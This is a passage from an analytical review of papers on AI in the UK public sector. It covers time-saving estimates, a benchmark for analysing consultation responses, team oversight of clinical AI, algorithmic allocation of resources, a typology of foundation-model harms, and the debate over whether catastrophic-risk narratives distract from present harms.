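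The estimates could also be too low, because task-based studies cover only the parts of the present way of working that AI could take over. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, notes that factories gained little from electric motors while they used them to turn the same central drive shaft as before. The large gains came decades later, when managers put a motor in each machine and rearranged the factory. If AI follows the same path, the biggest savings may come from dropping steps altogether, which a list of existing tasks would not show.

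### MIMDE: testing models on consultation responses

Both estimates rely on judgements about what AI can do. In 2024 the group also tested models directly on analysing written answers to a public consultation, a task familiar to government departments. In *MIMDE* (short for multi-insight multi-document extraction), Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024), including Hashem, asked models to list the distinct points in a set of answers and then match each point to the answers that contained it.

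Checking a model's work requires answers that people have already labelled, which are expensive to produce. The researchers paid about 1,000 people to answer five questions, on subjects such as pavement parking and the voting age, and another 1,875 to label the answers. They also had language models write a synthetic set of answers. The human set cost £7,772 and the synthetic set £443. They then ran 20 models on both sets to see whether the synthetic one would rank the models similarly.

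Models that were better at finding the points in synthetic answers also tended to be better at finding them in human answers. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71 for recall, the share of the true points that a model found. For matching points to answers, the correlation was only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that the models writing the synthetic answers sometimes left out points they had been told to include, which would make the labels wrong. A department could therefore use synthetic answers to shortlist models, but it would need human answers to check whether a model can count how many people made each point.

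The scores are now out of date. The best model found 80% of the points in the human answers. GPT-4, the best at matching, made only 46% of the correct matches, yet a researcher at the time could reasonably have rated consultation analysis as well suited to generative AI. Newer models will still face the problem that the three people labelling each answer agreed on the full set of points in only 23% of cases, so even a perfect system would have no single correct answer to find.

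### How better AI affects the two figures

AI has become much more capable since both studies. The line between routine and non-routine tasks matters less now that models can handle many tasks that nobody could write rules for, so a new version of the transactions paper would probably put the automatable share above 84%, but this would barely change its headline estimate. Even if all 143 million transactions were highly automatable, saving a minute on each would free up 1,400 person-years instead of 1,200. Better AI matters far more for the time saved on each transaction, because a system that can process a whole application might save much more time than one that drafts a letter.

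The 41% is probably too low as well, if it still means the share of work that AI could support. The increase is likely to be smaller in healthcare, where much of the work is physical or depends on talking to patients in person.

The diaries are also out of date, because many public sector workers have started using generative AI since February 2024. Some may already spend less time on emails and drafting than the survey recorded. If so, they have already made some of the potential time savings in the 41%, and only new diaries could show how much. The UK Statistics Authority reported in 2025 that the ONS would review how often to repeat the survey, and that changing use of AI was one possible reason to repeat it.

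## Papers on oversight, allocation and the harms of AI

Hashem co-wrote four papers in 2023 and 2024 on problems such as how people should check the work of AI systems in public services, and how to decide who gets help first when there isn't enough for everyone. The papers rely on documents and other people's research, and none of them studied an AI system in use. They can therefore draw distinctions, find gaps in a literature and suggest hypotheses, but they can't show how common a problem is or whether a remedy works.

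### Oversight by teams

Policies on high-stakes AI often call for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can step in when an algorithm makes a prediction or decision. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) argues that this overlooks how hospitals already oversee decisions. A consultant (a senior specialist) questions a junior doctor about the junior's decisions, and training bodies, regulators and courts influence how both behave. AI could disturb any part of this arrangement, so the paper calls for hospitals to plan for a "team in the loop".

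They describe the arrangement with a tool from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Ostrom's "rules in use" are the rules people would cite if a colleague asked them to justify what they did, whether or not anyone had written them down. The first version of the paper already relies on these rules, and a later version names them in its title. Of the seven types, the authors consider five the most relevant to clinical oversight:

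| Type of rule | Junior doctor and consultant | What AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position: who holds which role | The junior makes some decisions and the consultant reviews them | Nobody has settled what role an AI system, or a data scientist, should have in the team |
| Boundary: how people enter and leave roles | Doctors qualify through a degree and long supervised training | Juniors may lose the practice they need to become good reviewers |
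| Aggregation: how a final decision comes about | A named consultant is responsible for each patient | Staff may defer to the system and stop considering alternatives too early |
| Information: who tells whom what | The consultant asks the junior to explain the reasoning | The system may not be able to answer follow-up questions |
| Payoff: rewards and sanctions | Juniors need good assessments, and both doctors risk disciplinary action | Doctors have less reason to train and check a system than a junior colleague |

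Suppose a junior doctor has read a scan using software that found nothing abnormal. The consultant would normally ask what the junior saw and which other diagnoses seemed possible. If the junior can only reply that the software found nothing, a human is still in the loop, but the consultant has learned very little. A junior who always works this way may also become a consultant who can't tell when the software is wrong.

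Legal responsibility is also unclear. The courts compare a junior doctor with a reasonable junior doctor, but there was no precedent for how far a reasonable doctor should trust a system that keeps changing as it learns. The later survey of doctors found similar uncertainty among those who used AI.

The paper is less useful for understanding bottom-up adoption, because it assumes that a hospital has deployed a system and that the team knows about it. A consultant can't question a junior about ChatGPT's advice without knowing that the junior asked for it.

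Teams are also imperfect overseers. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that juniors may be reluctant to speak up, and they studied hierarchies because these are common, not because they work best. They suggest bringing data scientists into clinical teams, but note that the NHS paid digital professionals as administrative or clerical staff and had few in senior positions. A consultant may take little notice of a colleague with that status.

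Two later papers make similar arguments. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that oversight becomes easier when a team is responsible for it, though AI may become harder to control if a company uses it in most of its teams. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of AI that helps to read head scans. It adds the task of monitoring many cases over time for errors that no single case would reveal, which is more than the junior and consultant can do between them. No known trial compares team oversight with a single reviewer, so the claim that teams make oversight easier remains a plausible hypothesis.

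### A framework for describing AI in institutions

Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) argue in *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* that researchers from different fields who study AI use the same words for different things and rarely connect their concepts. They call this the "relational problem", and fairness is their main example. In machine learning, fairness is often a formula applied to an algorithm's results, while other scholars see it as a property of social and legal systems. A department could therefore buy software that passes a fairness test and still treat people unjustly.

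The proposed framework sorts concepts into three domains:

- Operational concepts describe how well a system works, such as accuracy, efficiency and reliability.
- Epistemic concepts concern what people can know about it, such as whether they can interpret its outputs or reproduce its results.
- Normative concepts cover values and rights, such as fairness, welfare and justice.

The paper applies the framework to software that suggests links to visitors on a government website. The framework prompts engineers to look beyond the accuracy of the suggestions and ask whether anyone can explain them, whether the service works on old devices, and whether it uses personal data or gives biased results. The answers depend on the setting. Good documentation of the data and model might be enough for a local government website, but if a national health service used similar software to recommend medication,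 it might also need a procedure for human checks.

This is a sensible checklist, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Straub and colleagues criticise. They deliberately leave the terms undefined and accept that a concept such as accountability may belong in more than one domain. Their ten open questions include how much researchers need to agree on which concepts belong in which domains, and whether some concepts should count for more than others.

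The evidence for the problem is indirect. Earlier reviews of two conferences on AI and society found that some topics, notably quantitative work on fairness, crowded out others. The reviews don't show that unclear links between concepts caused this, and the paper mentions funding and corporate influence as other possible causes.

Only the same six people are known to have used the framework. They organised their next literature review around its three domains, which shows that it is usable but not that it helps anyone else.

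### Allocating scarce public resources

*Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on algorithms that allocate resources such as hospital appointments, organs and housing. The researchers screened 1,070 papers from 2020 to 2023 and analysed 75, of which 71% were about healthcare.

About three-quarters of the papers took what the review calls a human-oriented perspective, which tries to serve people as well as possible with the resources available. With a fixed number of beds, for example, an algorithm might minimise waiting times. A resource-oriented algorithm would instead find the smallest number of beds that keeps waiting times acceptable. The review leaves open whether that is an ethical way to treat patients.

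At least 60% of the papers took an aggregate approach, which considers everyone together and uses mathematical optimisation to get the best total result. The others mostly used machine learning to rank individuals.

Whichever method they use, designers must choose a goal, and reasonable goals can conflict. Suppose three patients need the same intensive care bed (the numbers are made up):

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance with the bed | Gain |
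| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| C | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

An algorithm that prioritises the most vulnerable gives the bed to A, one that prioritises the best outcome after treatment gives it to C, and one that prioritises the greatest benefit gives it to B. Choosing B also gives the most expected survivors, 1.75 out of three, compared with 1.55 for A and 1.45 for C. In the review, healthcare and disaster studies most often prioritised vulnerability, while transplant studies favoured outcomes, and computing power cannot settle which of these priorities is right.

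Most of the papers said little about such choices. Only 32% gave an ethical basis for their goal, and 22% allowed some flexibility, such as by describing a lung transplant tool that lets policymakers set the balance between fairness and efficiency. Around 20% considered whether people could understand the algorithm's decisions. Making decisions understandable may require a simpler, less accurate model. Only three of the 75 papers checked for bias.

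Among the papers that reported before-and-after values, algorithms improved waiting times by an average of 49%, resource use by 46% and survival by 20%. Esnaashari and colleagues see potential for considerable gains across the public sector, but I'd read these averages more cautiously.

The averages probably overstate the improvement a typical public service could expect, because researchers are more likely to publish figures when their algorithm beats the existing system, and few of the papers dealt with welfare or homelessness.

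*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) analyses two common algorithm designs, one that serves people in order of priority tier and one that adds up weighted criteria. It finds that gaps between people's chances of receiving help can grow without limit as resources become scarce. For instance, if nearly everyone in the top tier belongs to one group, other groups' chances fall towards zero as places run out. This happens even when the algorithm has assessed every person correctly, so checking its predictions for bias would not be enough to prevent it.

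### Harms of foundation models

The fourth paper is the one most relevant to AI safety. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers, nearly all published between January 2018 and July 2023. They sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories:

| Category | Papers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
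| Bias and societal prejudices | 72 | Stereotypes, political bias |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | False information, manipulation |
| Unreliable performance | 44 | Inaccurate or toxic outputs |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | Phishing, data leaks |
| Privacy | 29 | Exposure of personal data |
| Systemic social and economic harms | 24 | Job losses, monopolies |
| Legal and regulatory violations | 21 | Copyright infringement |
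| Environmental effects | 19 | Energy and water use |
| Misuse | 19 | Surveillance, biological misuse |
| Lock-in and opacity | 15 | Reliance on proprietary software |
| Overdependence on AI | 11 | Poorer decisions or relationships |
| Data harms | 8 | Toxic or poor-quality datasets |
| Value misalignment | 2 | Chatbot outputs that clash with a user's values |
| Extreme or catastrophic risks | 2 | Irreversible harm to whole societies |

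The paper also sorts these harms into three levels: individual, social and biospheric (affecting ecosystems, animals and the planet). One harm can spread across levels. A biased image may offend the person who sees it, and a very large number of them can entrench prejudice throughout a society. Mining for computer hardware can injure workers, break up communities and damage the environment.

From this review, the twelve authors argue that AI governance is misdirected. They say research has documented many present harms, which fall hardest on marginalised communities, while initiatives such as the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process have concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. In their view, this focus has tended to draw attention away from present harms. They attribute the imbalance partly to private interests and geopolitics, and they want governance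 to be based on observable evidence.

The paper's argument is about proportion. It calls the research behind warnings of extinction "scant and broadly disputed", but does not claim that catastrophe is impossible or that governments should ignore it. The position is a joint one, and Hashem is listed seventh among the authors. Bright and Esnaashari, Hashem's most frequent co-authors, are not listed.

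The review is good evidence that researchers had raised a wide range of concerns. It is much weaker evidence about how much attention catastrophic risk deserves, for several reasons:

- The number of papers on a risk measures researchers' interest, not the risk's likelihood or severity.
- The search left out books, opinion pieces and reports from outside academic publishing, where much of the debate about catastrophic risk took place.
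- The authors define extreme risks as "speculative", so a severe risk with solid evidence behind it would have to go in another category.
- Biological misuse and cyberattacks, two possible routes to catastrophe, already count under other headings.

The review also interprets low counts inconsistently. Only about a tenth of the papers addressed environmental harm, which it treats as a reason for more research. Even fewer addressed extreme risks, which it treats as a sign that governance has overemphasised them. The literature it covers stops in 2023, so it can't settle what more capable models might do now.

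### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more than catastrophe did. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

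That is strong evidence against distraction among newspaper readers, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues were writing about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Distraction is still possible there, because summits have limited sessions and regulators have limited staff.

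In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) address the institutional version more directly. They reconstruct the distraction argument from the popular media, including the claims that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI and lets technology executives dominate policy. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, and think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. They also note that academics and civil society figures, as well as executives, signed the best-known public warning. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the objection is fair, because investment rising at the same time as talk of existential risk does not show that the talk caused it.

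Researchers could better test the claim about distraction by comparing summit agendas, research grants and regulators' staffing before and after 2023 to see whether work on discrimination or privacy shrank as work on catastrophic risk grew. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not do this, so their claim is unproven at the level that matters most to them.

The dispute is also about priorities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses ordinary risk management to argue for taking severe risks seriously, on the grounds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, calling a risk speculative is not enough reason to dismiss it. The paper also suggests that people should care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them.

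Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that many harms are too hard to trace to weigh precisely against benefits, and that such calculations overlook who holds power and who bears the damage. They would probably not accept a simple calculation of probability times harm. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about how much of its budget a regulator should spend on preventing it.

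The division between the two camps may be less sharp than either suggests. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a firm boundary between catastrophic and other harms. The typology partly supports this, because it covers both kinds of harm and stresses that small harms can build up into large ones. Some measures would also address both camps' concerns, such as testing a model for leaks of private data or for its ability to help with cyberattacks before a public body adopts it.
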